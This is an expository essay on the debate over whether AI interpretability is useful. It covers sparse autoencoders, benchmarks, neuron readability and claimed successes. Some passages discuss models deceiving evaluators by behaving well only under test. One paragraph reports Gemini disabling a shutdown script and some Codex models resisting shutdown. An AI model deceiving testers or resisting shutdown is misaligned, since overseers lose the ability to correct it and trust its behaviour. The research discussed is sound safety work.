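Some of Segerie's readers objected to asking for the uses in advance. One wrote that nobody could have described the applications of electricity before anybody understood it, and that Galileo would have struggled to give a practical reason for studying astronomy. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced that Nanda's team was giving up ambitious reverse-engineering in favour of work it could measure on practical tasks. A commenter responded with the same argument, asking readers to imagine Newton or Darwin having to predict how their theories would change the world and consider only plans that might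 work within ten years. Potts adds that people thought number theory irrelevant until it became the basis of modern encryption.

These examples are all successes chosen with hindsight. A list of obscure fields that stayed useless would be longer, but nobody compiles one. Segerie answered that the argument would justify any research, so people still have to compare the prospects of particular projects. The reader who mentioned Galileo agreed that too many junior researchers were probably choosing interpretability. The sceptic who opens the debate in *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* considers current work far from useful but admits that it is hard to be confident a new field will fail.

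On AXRP, Casper gave three reasons for moving some, but not all, effort from basic science to engineering. First, very powerful AI might arrive soon, and people would then need working tools quickly. Second, most interpretability research by safety researchers was already basic science, so a better balance meant more engineering. Third, researchers who never apply what they learn struggle to tell whether they are making progress. He said that people had been making much the same promises since about 2017, without remarkable results.

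Six years is a short time in the history of a science, so the lack of results by 2023 does not show that the basic research will fail. Casper's third reason is stronger because it holds however long the science takes. The reply from history applies to a paper that offers only to improve our understanding of networks, but not to one that promises a debugging tool and never tries to debug anything.

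### Benchmarks in a young field

Another reply is that researchers need to know what they are looking at before they measure it. *Reflections on Qualitative Research*, by Olah and Jermyn, points out that people discovered cells by looking through a microscope, long before cancer researchers could count white blood cells. A number can mislead people who don't yet know what it measures. Anscombe's quartet, for example, consists of four sets of points that have the same averages, spread and correlation but look completely different when plotted. In Olah and Jermyn's own research on splitting a network's activations into features, summary statistics suggested that a change to the method was very promising, and they had to look at the features themselves to find out that it wasn't.

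Olah and Jermyn argue that an observation can be trustworthy without statistics if it has a "signal of structure", a pattern too detailed to be noise that also cannot have come from the instrument or any source other than the thing observed. Robert Hooke's drawings of cells, for example, would have been important even if he had looked at hundreds of dull specimens first. This partly answers the complaint about cherry-picking, because one good example is enough to show that something exists. The argument does not support saliency maps, because, as they note, the striking patterns in those maps may come mostly from the original picture.

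They also accept that researchers can very easily fool themselves with this kind of work. An image that looks like a dog might be far too detailed to have arisen by chance, which would show that the network had learned something about dogs. But a researcher would still need an experiment, such as removing the neuron, to learn what the neuron does with that information.

The trojan benchmark shows how a test can narrow a field. A researcher trying to beat its record would have to work on generating images, even if a better way to explain single decisions would help more people. Casper and colleagues accept this risk and say there should be more than one benchmark. But Olah and Jermyn are mainly concerned about measures that may not track the property researchers care about. Finding a planted fault is much closer to an engineer's real job than, for example, measuring how closely a sparse autoencoder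 reproduces a model's activations. Their warning is a reason to choose tasks carefully and keep looking at the raw results, but debugging tools should still have to find bugs.

### Deception that tests might miss

Safety researchers study a model's internals partly to detect deception, a reason most engineers do not share. Räuker and colleagues define a deceptive system as one that gives false or incomplete information when it could give the truth, and argue that nobody can establish this just by watching how it behaves in use. Testers can also ask questions whose answers they already know or set up situations designed to elicit lies, but a model that recognises a test could behave well until the test is over.

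Potts says that if his livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, he would rely in the near term on large teams of people and AIs trying to make the model misbehave. He would also invest seriously in interpretability for the long term, because he expects behavioural tests to become inadequate as the stakes rise and situations become more adversarial.

Segerie preferred to read the reasoning that models write out before they answer, and to design models so that this reasoning stays readable. Hubinger, whose scale Segerie had used, replied that detecting deception without interpretability would be even harder, since a model can deceive people without writing down that it is doing so.

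Casper agrees that studying internals could help, but denies that interpretability is the only way to do it. In the sequence he compares deception to a trojan, because both involve bad behaviour that appears only in circumstances the tests did not cover. He recommends more work on latent adversarial training, which trains a model to behave well even when developers disturb its activations. Developers would not have to discover the trigger or explain the network. Segerie also finds the method promising, but warns that a model can withstand small disturbances and still become deceptive.

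The limits of behavioural tests are a good reason to fund research on model internals, but they don't show that the present tools can detect deception. Casper's rule that interpretability tools should be judged by the same standard as other methods applies here too. In a fair trial, researchers would plant deceptive behaviour in some models and not others, then give one team interpretability tools and another team ordinary tests, with the same amount of time for each.

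## From 2024: the same complaints against the study of network internals

By 2024 many researchers who might have used interpretability tools in such a trial were working on sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which are meant to turn a network's activations into concepts people can name. Within two years critics were making the same complaints about SAEs as about LIME and saliency maps. Simple baselines often did better, and SAEs found plausible features even in untrained networks.

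### How a sparse autoencoder works

Anthropic noted in its 2023 announcement of *Towards Monosemanticity* that researchers can record every neuron in a network and switch any of them off. But individual neurons seemed to be poor units of explanation, because many respond to unrelated things. The best-known example, a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading theory was superposition, in which a network that has more concepts than neurons stores each concept as a pattern across several neurons, and the patterns overlap.

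Suppose a layer has two neurons but must represent three facts about a loan applicant:

missed a payment = (1, 0)  
student = (−0.5, 0.87)  
self-employed = (−0.5, −0.87)

The first neuron is at −0.5 both for students and for self-employed people, so no single label fits it. An SAE tries to recover the three patterns from the activations alone. It has two steps:

z = σ(xW + b)  
x̂ = zV + c

x is the list of activations, and z is a longer list with one strength for each feature. The SAE learns the numbers in W, V, b and c, and σ sets any strength below a threshold to zero. The second step computes x̂, an approximation of the original activations. In the example, a well-trained SAE would compare a student's activations with each pattern, get about −0.5, 1 and −0.5, and set the negative values to zero. That leaves one active feature, "student", whose pattern reproduces the activations exactly.

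Training adjusts the learned numbers to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (number of active features)

The first term is the reconstruction error, and λ is the penalty for each active feature, like the penalty for each extra rule in CORELS. Without this penalty, the SAE could describe the student just as accurately with strengths of 1, 2 and 1 for the three features, because the surplus cancels out. If λ is 0.1, the penalty is 0.3 for that description and 0.1 for the one with a single feature.

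Researchers don't specify which concepts an SAE should find. Once the SAE is trained, a language model usually labels each feature based on the passages that activate it most. Researchers can then amplify a feature and see how the behavior of the model being studied changes. At the AI Engineer World's Fair in 2025, Mark Bissell of the startup Goodfire gave the example of a feature in Anthropic's model Claude that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. When researchers amplified it, Claude brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations.

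SAEs therefore seemed to answer several earlier criticisms. The weak point in Krishnan's case for direct testing was that it could miss a bias nobody had thought to test for, and SAEs might reveal such a bias. They also let researchers control a model by editing it, as Casper wanted. But a striking example like the bridge doesn't show that SAEs control a model better than simpler methods.

### AxBench

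*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, January 2025) made that comparison on two small open models from Google, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, at two layers each, with 500 concepts per layer. The concepts came from published labels of SAE features, which should have favoured SAEs.

The steering test measured how well each method could make the model include a given concept in its answers to ordinary instructions. Another language model rated each answer 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency. The score was the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which counts as 0 if any rating is 0, so a fluent answer about the Golden Gate Bridge that doesn't follow the instruction at all scores 0.

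The detection test used AUC to measure how well each method distinguished passages that contained the concept from passages that didn't. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect detection gives 1.

| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting: ask the model | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA: train a small set of extra weights | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1: the team's own new method | 0.938 | 0.543 |
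| Difference in average activations | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen using labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Counting the words in the passage | 0.914 | – |
| Integrated gradients | 0.426 | – |

Prompting meant putting an instruction to include the concept before the user's request, and it beat the SAE in about 94% of comparisons. The difference in averages is almost as simple. A researcher takes the model's average activations on passages with the concept, subtracts the average on passages without it, and adds the result to the model's activations to steer it.

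Poor labels seem to have caused much of the trouble in detection. The SAE's detection score rose from 0.695 to 0.917 when the researchers used 144 examples per concept to choose the best feature, instead of relying on the published label. Wu and colleagues accept that automatic labels tend to describe particular words and miss more abstract ideas. However, choosing better features did not improve steering. Detection was also an easy task, since a program that only counted words, without using the model's internals, scored 0.914.

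Linear probes were among the best detectors but steered worse than SAEs, possibly in part because of suppressors. A probe that computes x₁ − x₂ uses x₂ to cancel interference, so steering along the probe's direction also changes x₂, which has nothing to do with the concept. The difference in averages excludes such a suppressor because its average is the same whether or not the concept is present.

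### Losing to plain probes

Steering was never the main purpose of SAEs, and a model trained to follow instructions is bound to respond well to prompts. In *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks* (March 2025), Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team tried to detect harmful intent in users' requests, a task that should have suited SAEs better. Some requests used jailbreaks, which are wordings designed to get past a model's refusals, and the final test used kinds of jailbreak that were absent from the training data.

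Ordinary probes were nearly perfect, and probes limited to a few SAE features did worse. The team had good reason to expect the SAE probes to do better. An ordinary probe uses all the activations, so it can pick up accidental patterns in its training examples. A probe that uses only a few features might avoid them, much as a short rule list might. The team then stopped giving priority to basic research on SAEs.

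Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found much the same in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*. Simple baselines without SAEs did about as well as SAEs at spotting accidental correlations and poor-quality data, uses for which SAEs had at first seemed promising. A follow-up post, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, says that SAE probes do not consistently beat baselines even under difficult conditions.

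The post also questions how researchers measured progress. Newer SAEs reconstructed activations more accurately, but that might not have made them more useful. Casper would have called reconstruction error an ad hoc measure. Google DeepMind later admitted that relying on it had been a mistake in its own work. Its team had spent much of 2024 trying to reduce the error without knowing how much was acceptable or what reducing it would let anyone do.

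These tests all had a known target, such as harmful intent, for which researchers could collect examples. The tests don't show whether SAEs, which need no such examples, are good at finding things nobody is looking for.

### Features in networks that have learned nothing

If SAEs are for discovery, researchers need to know whether what they find is real. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied the idea behind the 2018 tests of saliency maps to SAEs. They trained SAEs on language models from the Pythia family and on copies of those models with random weights. In many settings, the SAEs for the random models reconstructed activations about as well as those for the trained models. Automatic labelling programs also gave the two sets of features similar scores for interpretability.

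Even in a random network, each word of the input has its own list of numbers, and the random layers preserve some trace of that list. A feature can therefore respond to a particular word even if the network has learned nothing about language. Such a pattern fails Olah and Jermyn's test for a trustworthy observation, because it may come from the text rather than the network.

Heap and colleagues recommend that researchers routinely include a random network for comparison. They also recommend measuring how abstract a feature is, because features for single words are the easiest to get by accident. They do not conclude that all the features SAEs find in trained models are spurious.

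*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) finds the same weakness across the field. Its title comes from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Standard software reported activity in the salmon's brain related to the people's emotions. The software tested many small regions separately, which makes false alarms likely. If each of 1,000 regions has a 5% chance of a false alarm, there will be about 50 false alarms.

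The proposed remedy is a statistical test. A researcher runs the whole analysis on the trained network and on B random versions of it, and calculates

p = (1 + number of random versions that score at least as well) / (B + 1)

With 100 random versions, p is below 0.05 only if at most four of them match the trained network, since 5/101 is 0.0495. Getting p below 0.05 requires at least 20 versions, and if there are exactly 20, it also requires that none of them match.

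The paper applied the test to probes. One experiment used probes to predict whether film reviews were positive from the activations of BERT, an older language model. Probes on every layer did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on a BERT with random weights. In another experiment, probes identified parts of speech, and only those on the middle layers passed the test. The other layers also contained the information, but a probe could have got most of it from the words themselves.

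A third experiment showed that the test can confirm a finding as well as reject one. Probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from a small Pythia model's representations of their names. The initial representations already explained about 45% of the variation in location. The trained layers improved that slightly, while random layers reduced it to about 38% by the final layer. The trained layers ended clearly ahead, so the model had learned some geography beyond what was in its initial representations of the names.

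### When several explanations fit

*Dead Salmons* calls the random-network test a low bar, because a trained network can also support several incompatible explanations. Its simplest example is a system with two pathways, either of which is enough to produce the output. Suppose two parts of a bank's network, A and B, both switch on when an applicant has missed a payment, and the network refuses the loan if either is on. A researcher who removes only A sees no change and may conclude that A does nothing, and the same is true of B. Yet either part alone reproduces the network's decisions, so two researchers could publish different explanations and both show that theirs works.

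Asking for the simplest explanation doesn't help, because the two are equally simple. But a researcher can take an applicant with no missed payments, switch on A and then B, and see that each causes a refusal. The paper recommends that researchers state which questions an explanation should answer, how uncertain it is, and whether other explanations fit equally well. It exempts exploratory work, whose purpose is to suggest hypotheses.

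### The reply to AxBench

The complaint about labels led to a partial defence of SAEs. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) labelled features without using a language model. They used posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where users tag their own posts with topics such as "baseball". They labelled a feature with a tag if it was often active in posts with that tag and rarely active in others. They kept the best 50 matches for each of 11 sites and tested the features in Gemma-2-9B using AxBench's scoring.

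At several sites, steering with these features scored about as well as LoRA had in the original experiment. The improvement also appeared in a layer that the researchers had not used while developing the method. Prompting was still better overall, but steering with the features nearly matched it at including the right concept.

The comparison with LoRA is not quite equal, because LoRA's score came from Wu and colleagues' concepts and the new topics seem to have been easier, since prompting also scored higher on them. The researchers also kept 50 good matches per site from an SAE with about 131,000 features. The chosen features steered better than random ones even with their old labels, so part of the gain came from choosing better features. The result shows that some SAE features control what their labels describe, which AxBench had put in doubt, but someone who needs to steer towards a particular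 concept may still find no good feature for it.

Jørgensen and Hansen don't recommend steering for products. They describe it as a controlled form of damage to the model and see its main value in research, as a way to check that a feature's label is right. If turning up the "baseball" feature makes the model write about baseball, the label isn't just a coincidence in the text used to choose it.

### Google DeepMind changes course

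Google DeepMind's team gave up ambitious reverse-engineering in December 2025, partly because the goal still seemed far out of reach. According to Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda for a podcast, Nanda thought the most ambitious version of the project was probably dead.

The team now starts with a goal that matters for safety and picks a task on current models that would show progress towards it. Researchers may still follow their curiosity, but the team advises them to stop after a fixed period, often about two weeks, and ask whether their findings help with any such task. It also advises them to try the simplest methods first, which Google DeepMind calls "method minimalism".

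One of the team's own investigations illustrates the rule. Google's Gemini sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems, which looked like self-preservation. In its written reasoning, Gemini seemed confused about whether to finish the problems or allow the shutdown. When the researchers told it that shutdown took priority, it always complied, so they didn't need to look at its activations. The explanation may not apply to other models, since another group found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clearer instruction.

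The team still considers SAEs powerful for discovering things nobody has specified in advance, but thinks researchers with a clear question do better to collect examples and train a probe. In an audit at Anthropic, SAEs were no better than a simpler steering method at changing a model's behaviour.

The commenter who had invoked Newton and Darwin also complained that much of AI safety had settled for small improvements and no longer tried to understand intelligence. Another commenter replied that small improvements account for most of the world's progress. The team answered the charge of giving up with "Maybe?", because it had dropped the goal of complete reverse-engineering but did not think AI safety required it.

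*The pragmatic interpretability trap* (2026) argues that studying a model's internals takes extra work that black-box methods don't require. It warns that if researchers judge both by performance on the same task, the interpretability work that survives will be whatever scores well, whether or not it helps anyone understand the model. This is a real risk with tasks such as steering. But the team also accepts tasks that test understanding directly, such as predicting what an intervention will do. An insight that allows no such prediction is hard to distinguish from a merely plausible explanation.

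Potts thought the talk of crisis was overdone. In *Methodological disaster zone*, he noted that after setbacks in post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into an assistant, researchers kept working and made progress rather than declaring their field in crisis.

### Two essays from 2025

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, had long been more pessimistic than Nanda's team. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), he and Laura Hiscott argued that mechanistic interpretability rested on a mistaken assumption. They compared a large network to the weather, a complex system that nobody forecasts by following individual molecules. In their view, there may be no account of a network's parts that is both short enough for a person to understand and accurate enough to be useful. They recommended working from the top down, starting with patterns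 across the whole network that correspond to concepts such as honesty.

After the change of course, Hendrycks commented on Google DeepMind's post that the outcome had been "entirely foreseeable". The disappointing results fit the essay's prediction. They are weaker evidence for the alternative it proposes, because AxBench also tested linear artificial tomography, a method from Hendrycks's top-down research. That method scored 0.127 at steering, slightly below SAEs, and 0.712 at detection, far below an ordinary probe.

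In April 2025 Amodei had argued for more research on internals in *The Urgency of Interpretability*. Amodei calls people's lack of understanding of AI "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology", as quoted in *Tracing Thought in Language Models*. According to Goodfire's *Intentional Design*, the essay also compares AI to a bus that the passengers can't slow down but can try to steer. Amodei expected very powerful systems within a few years, and set Anthropic the goal of being able to detect most problems in a model through interpretability by 2027.

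Amodei argues that people urgently need to understand network internals, while Hendrycks and Hiscott question whether they can. Both could be right. Urgency is a reason to spend more on safety, but it favours reverse-engineering only if that work is likely to produce results in time.

### Are the neurons readable after all?

In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, who had helped discover the neuron for cats and cars, challenged the assumption behind SAEs and argued that the field had misread its most famous evidence. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argues that most neurons have an understandable job, so researchers can study them directly without training a second network to untangle them.

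Under the new interpretation, the cat-and-car neuron responds to a V shape that cats and cars share, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in *MIT Technology Review*. Cammarata adds that he and Chris Olah never showed another circuit like the one that introduced superposition, in which a car feature seemed to spread into neurons for dogs. No later part of the network uses the supposedly hidden car feature.

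Cammarata proposes that neurons come to detect several things by growing from one to the next. In a language model, one neuron began by detecting "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might call these unrelated. Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 with improvements that help deep layers learn. The share of neurons in the last layer that were easy to interpret rose from almost none to 99–100%, with no change to the model's size or training data.

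For language models, the main evidence is an audit of Qwen3-32B, a Chinese open model. The audit counts each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate halves. About 90% of these halves had one main function, about 7% had two related functions, and 2 to 4% were not yet understood. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata started had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, though in a different model and with weaker tools.

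Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and the audit preliminary, and warns that the percentages depend on where researchers draw the line between one job and two. This is a serious limitation. The path from "iy" to "do it yourself" makes sense once somebody has pointed it out, but a determined reader might find a path between almost any two jobs. Cammarata also watched a neuron grow during training, which is better evidence than a path imagined afterwards.

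### The evidence from Goodfire's companion paper

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a more technical study that Cammarata co-authored, followed in November. It concludes that neurons are sparse, that short descriptions can capture what they do, and that people can predict the neurons' behaviour from those descriptions.

The most quoted figure concerns sparsity. When the researchers set the weakest 92% of neuron activations to zero for each token (a word or piece of a word), the model's loss, a measure of its errors in predicting the next token, rose by just 2.9%. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, points out that this figure came from a single model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which is divided into sections called experts and uses only some of them for each token. The researchers kept 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts and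 did not prune one expert that is always on.

The same post tested 23 models with the same limit on the rise in loss. In the Gemma 3 family, the smallest model had to keep 37.9% of its neurons for each token and the largest 21.5%. Although the share falls as models grow, the number of neurons rises, and the largest model needs about 20 times as many as the smallest. The number matters more than the share to someone trying to follow a model's reasoning. Even at 320 neurons per layer, a model with 40 layers would use 12,800 on every token.

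Sparsity also doesn't guarantee readability, since a neuron can be active rarely and still make no sense. A small average rise in loss could hide a large effect on rare behaviour, which is often what safety researchers most want to find. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) raises the related concern that a great deal depends on which prompts researchers use to study the neurons, because people wanted interpretability partly to anticipate harmful behaviour in unfamiliar situations.

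### Doubts about what legible neurons would provide

*MIT Technology Review* also reported two sceptical reactions, according to *Media Monitor*. Potts said that the essay was little more than a hunch and made none of the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that works on AI safety theory, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models.

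Hilton's 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% may not contradict each other, because someone could say what nearly every neuron does and still not know how the neurons together produce an answer. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) describe one obstacle to working that out in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*. Even if researchers had a perfect list of features, the weights would appear to connect many unrelated ones, because all the features interact through the same limited space. Turner and colleagues at Anthropic still accept the theory of superposition, which Cammarata disputes.

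Two other researchers, both at Anthropic, have since tested whether neurons are useful. Goodfire has a commercial interest in the answer. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that the head of OpenAI took a particular interest in Cammarata's work during talks about a possible acquisition or partnership.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined both what activates a neuron and what it adds to the model's output. One neuron in a Llama model responds to questions about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and to questions about the Gospels. In both cases, it makes the model more likely to write "John". In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

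They read these outputs with a tool called the J-lens. In July 2026 Anthropic had also announced that it had discovered a "J-space", a hidden space inside its language models that influences their reasoning. That discovery may help people understand the models, but only a comparison with simpler methods could show that it helps people do a practical job better.

Shone and Dunlap made such comparisons for neurons in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026). Neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did. They detected harmful text better than a search for keywords or similar passages, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, which also outperformed SAEs in Google DeepMind's tests. The advantage of neurons is that researchers can use them without first collecting examples or training anything.

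## What defenders say the field has achieved

Defenders of explainable AI answer these criticisms by citing cases where they say an explanation led to something useful. To judge such a case, a sceptic needs to know what people found or improved, whether the explanation method was responsible, and whether a simpler method would have done as well.

### Horses, pinball and aeroplanes

The best-known case concerns photographs of horses. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019), Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues compared a deep neural network with a classifier that used an older technique, Fisher vectors. Both recognised horses accurately in PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of 9,963 images.

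The researchers drew heat maps with layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes a model's output back through its layers and divides it among the pixels as scores. The deep network's map highlighted the horse and rider. On some pictures, the older classifier's map highlighted the lower left corner, where a tag gave the photograph's source. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag.

The team then checked this without relying on the maps. Cutting the tag out of horse pictures greatly weakened the older classifier's decision but left the deep network's almost unchanged. Pasting a tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the older classifier's label from "car" to "horse".

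Those edits prove the fault even if the heat maps were unfaithful. The maps only had to suggest where to look, which is much easier than showing what a model computes. Simpler methods could also have found the tag, such as covering each corner of the pictures in turn or looking through the horse photographs. But nobody had noticed it, although the collection was a common benchmark, and an ordinary accuracy test could not expose the fault because the test pictures had tags too. The explanation method therefore deserves credit for the discovery.

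Another example in the same paper is less impressive. A neural network played an Atari pinball game better than people do, and as its training went on, the heat maps stopped highlighting the flippers. The researchers looked at the games and found, as anyone watching could have, that the network never used the flippers and instead nudged the table so that the ball kept rolling over a high-scoring switch.

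People also miss things when they look through heat maps one at a time. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore wrote a program, SpRAy, that groups a model's similar heat maps together. It revealed a fault in how the deep network, which had looked sound on horses, recognised aeroplanes. The network accepted only square images, so software filled in the borders of the others. On aeroplane pictures this padding was mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to treat it as a sign of an aeroplane. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output. The team had already inspected heat maps for all 20 categories by eye and missed this, so a set of maps that looks sensible is poor evidence that a model is sound.

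### Chest X-rays

During the COVID-19 pandemic, several groups reported neural networks that could detect the disease in chest X-rays. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020), DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (one of SHAP's inventors) found that such networks relied on features unrelated to the disease and failed on X-rays from new hospitals. DeGrave and colleagues blamed the way researchers had collected the training images. If the X-rays of infected and uninfected patients come from different places, a network can score well by recognising where an X-ray was taken.

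According to Physics World's *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, the team first tried the models on new datasets and saw their performance drop. They then looked for the cause using saliency maps, programs that transform images, and hand-edited X-rays. The explanation methods therefore deserve credit for helping to find the cause, but an ordinary test had already revealed the problem.

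Finding the cause still matters, because a developer who guesses wrong may choose the wrong remedy. One plausible remedy was to collect all the images from a single region. The University of Washington, where the team worked, reports that models trained on such a dataset also did worse on outside data.

DeGrave and colleagues add that testing on outside data is not enough, because a shortcut may also work at the new hospital, as the asthma pattern might have. An explanation might then reveal a fault that accuracy figures would miss, although in this study the accuracy figures did reveal it.

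A later method looks for shortcuts without explaining any diagnostic model. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes "detectives", networks that each detect one suspected shortcut, such as image sharpness. If a detective can distinguish a dataset's COVID-positive X-rays from its negative ones, with an AUC significantly different from 0.5, the dataset contains that shortcut. The method found sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, a public dataset made by computer scientists, but not in three datasets curated by medical professionals.

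A hospital could run this check before training a diagnostic model. But each detector finds only the shortcut it was built to find, while a heat map can draw attention to one that nobody suspected. Heat maps are worse at showing shortcuts that are spread across the whole picture, such as sharpness or contrast, so a careful developer has reason to use both methods.

### Lessons from a chess program

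In these cases, people already knew what a horse or an infected lung looked like. An explanation could be more valuable if a model has learned something that people don't know. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, tried to extract new ideas from AlphaZero, a self-taught chess program that plays better than any person. They published a revised version in 2025 as *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*.

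AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. For a given position, the researchers took the continuation that AlphaZero preferred and a worse one that it had considered. They then looked for a direction v in the network's activations such that

v · zₜ⁺ ≥ v · zₜ⁻ for every step t

where zₜ⁺ and zₜ⁻ are the activations at step t of the better and worse continuations. Many directions may satisfy this, so they chose the one whose entries have the smallest total size, which tends to make most of the entries zero. The result is a candidate concept, meaning something that the better continuation has more of. For plans that work by avoiding something, they reversed the inequality.

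Most candidates were useless, so the researchers filtered them in two ways. They first tested whether an earlier version of AlphaZero, which chose the same move as the final version less than 20% of the time, could learn each concept. They trained it on some positions that illustrated the concept and tested it on others. This removed 97.6% of the candidates. They then discarded 27.1% of the remainder because patterns from human games described them as well as patterns from AlphaZero's games did. At these rates, fewer than 20 of every 1,000 candidates would survive both filters.

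Four of the world's best players took part in the final test: Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each solved puzzles based on three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The paper does not say which player got which score.

| Grandmaster | Correct before studying | Correct afterwards |
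|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, the players solved 25% of the puzzles before studying AlphaZero's solutions and 47% afterwards. In one puzzle, AlphaZero moved a bishop to a square from which it would soon have to retreat. The point was to tempt Black into advancing a pawn, which weakened Black's king enough for White to give up a queen for a knight and a bishop several moves later. The grandmaster had moved the bishop straight to its final square. That player solved none of the four puzzles for this concept before studying the solutions and two afterwards.

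Scores improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, but their own counts imply a standard error of at least about 0.3. The gain is still probably more than luck. The researchers call the result a proof of concept and accept that the puzzles varied in difficulty. They also accept that the first round may have primed the players to look for strange moves in general, though they think such experienced players are less susceptible to this.

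It is less clear how much the explanation method contributed. The grandmasters saw AlphaZero's moves, not the direction v or a description of any concept, and chess players had already learned from such moves by studying its games. The method chose which positions to show. To find out whether it chose well, the researchers would have needed a second group of grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's solutions to randomly chosen positions.

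The researchers did run that comparison with computer programs as the students. Programs trained on positions that illustrated a concept improved much more than programs trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games, so the method does seem to pick instructive examples. But the programs trained on concept positions also improved more on random positions, which suggests that part of the benefit had little to do with the particular concept.

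Casper, who had set a high standard for useful interpretability research, wrote in 2024 that this work was perhaps the most impressive so far, because it might have been hard to help expert players in any other way. Segerie also admired it, but saw it as closer to a detailed study of AlphaZero's behaviour, guided by some analysis of its internals. He expected future general-purpose AI systems to be able to teach people such ideas directly.

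### A new class of antibiotics

Drug discovery offers a more obviously practical example. In 2023 Wong and colleagues reported in *Nature* that they had used explainable neural networks to find a new structural class of antibiotics. They measured the effects of 39,312 compounds on the bacterium *Staphylococcus aureus* and on human cells, trained networks on the results, and used the networks to screen about 12 million other compounds. For the most promising ones, they used an explanation algorithm to look for the part of the molecule that accounted for the prediction. The team tested 283 compounds in the laboratory and found a class that reduced drug-resistant infections in mice.

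The experiments on mice show that the compounds work, whether or not the explanations were faithful. The networks did the screening, and a black box could have produced the same ranking. The explanations helped the chemists group the compounds into structural classes and decide which to pursue, and active compounds were more common in those classes. But a chemist could also look for structures shared by the highest-ranked compounds. The explanations contributed to finding the class only to the extent that they guided the chemists better than this simpler search would have.

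### Better models

Potts thinks it is unfair to say that interpretability has not improved AI systems. His earliest example is from 2013, when Zeiler and Fergus developed a way to draw what the parts of an image classifier respond to. The drawings revealed problems in the early layers of the leading classifier of the time, and Zeiler and Fergus redesigned those layers to make a more accurate classifier. The higher accuracy is evidence that the new design was better, regardless of how useful the drawings were. They might have found the same improvement by trying different designs, but training each network took days, so a good hint was valuable.

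Another of Potts's examples is the discovery of induction heads, parts of a language model that find an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy what came after it. If "Harry Potter" has already appeared in a text, they help the model predict "Potter" after the next "Harry". Researchers used this discovery to improve state-space models, a rival design that reads text with a fixed amount of memory and was poor at this kind of copying. Potts mentions two of the resulting models, H3 and BASED. Knowing the mechanism gave designers a precise ability to aim for, although they could also have found the weakness by comparing the words that each type of model predicted badly.

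Register tokens may be the most convincing example. Transformers that process images divide each picture into patches, and researchers found that some of these models were using patches of dull background to store information about the whole picture. When the researchers added a few spare slots, called registers, to hold this information, the models improved. The fault was in how the network used its activations, so it would have been hard to detect from an accuracy score.

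Potts also claims, much more broadly, that all major innovations in AI come from extensive analysis of how networks learn and behave, and he counts this analysis as interpretability work even when it is informal and intuitive. His example is positional encodings, which tell a language model the order of the words. Better encodings helped make it possible for models to read very long texts, and he describes the research behind them as guided by interpretability "in a broad sense".

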